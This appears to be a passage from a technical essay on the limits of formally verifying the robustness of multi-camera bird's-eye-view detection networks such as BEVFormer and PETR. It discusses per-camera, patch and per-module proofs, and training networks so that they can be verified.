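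For a BEV network, this would remove most of the memory problem. If each of six cameras has four uncertain numbers, every score needs two functions with 24 coefficients each. PETR's 122 million scores then take 23 gigabytes per layer, down from 12.6 petabytes. If only one camera is uncertain, they take 3.9 gigabytes. A verifier can also split the range of each uncertain number. Halving all four ranges for one camera gives 16 cases, which are easy to check, but halving all 24 ranges for six cameras gives 16.8 million.

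Such a proof would show that the network tolerates every change the image model can produce, but not that the image model is right. A proof about brightness does not cover dirt on the lens, and the step from a few numbers to millions of pixels adds relaxation error. The choice of numbers also affects which images the proof must cover. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that earlier image generators had extra inputs without physical meaning. Verifiers had to give these inputs wide ranges, which produced many images that the camera would never see. The paper's own generator computes the image from the physical state alone.

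*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) goes further and derives the network's parameters from camera geometry instead of learning them. It gives a deterministic bound on the error in the estimated position and orientation, provided that the noise in a black-and-white image of the target stays within a set limit. This works because the target's shape is known in advance. The shape of every pedestrian can't be specified in advance, but the part of a BEV network that projects from map to camera already follows from calibration.

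### One camera or one patch at a time

Letting only one camera's image vary reduces BEVFormer's uncertain inputs to 4.32 million, which is still 1,406 times as many as in the benchmark. All features from the other five images become constants. The map cells that only those five cameras see are also constant in the first layer, but later layers spread the uncertainty across the map.

A separate proof for each of the six cameras would not cover changes to all six images at once. Suppose two cameras see the same car, its score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, and changes to either image can lower the score by up to 0.2. Each camera's proof succeeds because the score stays at 0.6 or above, but changes to both images could lower it to 0.4.

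A patch involves far fewer values. If a car fills 200 × 150 pixels, a patch covering 1% of that area has 300 pixels and 900 colour values, fewer than a CIFAR-10 image. But a patch may have any colours, so each value can vary by 127.5 steps either side of the middle of its range instead of by 1, which makes the bounds much looser. The proof would also cover only one position of the patch, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that for many objects even that proof is impossible.

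### Proofs for one module

A developer could verify the backbone, the view transformation and the detection head separately. A proof about the head would show that the detections stay correct as long as no map value changes by more than, say, 0.1. That result extends to changes in the camera images only if the backbone and view transformation are proved to keep map changes within the same limit. If they are only proved to keep changes within 0.8, the proofs can't be combined.

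Measurements by Zhu and colleagues give reason to expect such a mismatch. They measured how much a ten-iteration attack of one brightness level changed the features leaving the backbone. The normalized mean square error was about 4.8 for both BEVFormer and DETR3D. Under the usual definition, the squared change was nearly five times the squared size of the features, so a proof about the later modules would have to tolerate changes larger than the features themselves.

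Proofs about individual modules would still help show where precision is lost. The view transformation is a good candidate, because its inputs and outputs are well defined. A proof could also cover faults that begin inside the network, such as rounding errors in the features on a low-precision chip, where the changes are small from the start.

### Networks trained for verification

The benchmark's developers trained their vision transformers mainly on attacked images. They also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, then chose the test images from the rest. Applying the same filter to BEVFormer's detections at one brightness step might leave few objects to verify.

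Training a BEV network on attacked images, or with a loss that keeps its bounds narrow, could change that. The developer could also remove a nonlinear step by choosing batch normalization, fixed sampling positions or constant depth weights. The proof would cover only the retrained network. The benchmark's 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers exceed 90%, suggests that these changes could greatly reduce accuracy.

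Robust training probably has to come before better bounds if the goal is a proof that covers all pixels. A ten-step attack on the retrained network is a good first test because it takes little compute. If the attack still reduces precision to a few points at one brightness step, there will be little robustness for a tighter verifier to prove.
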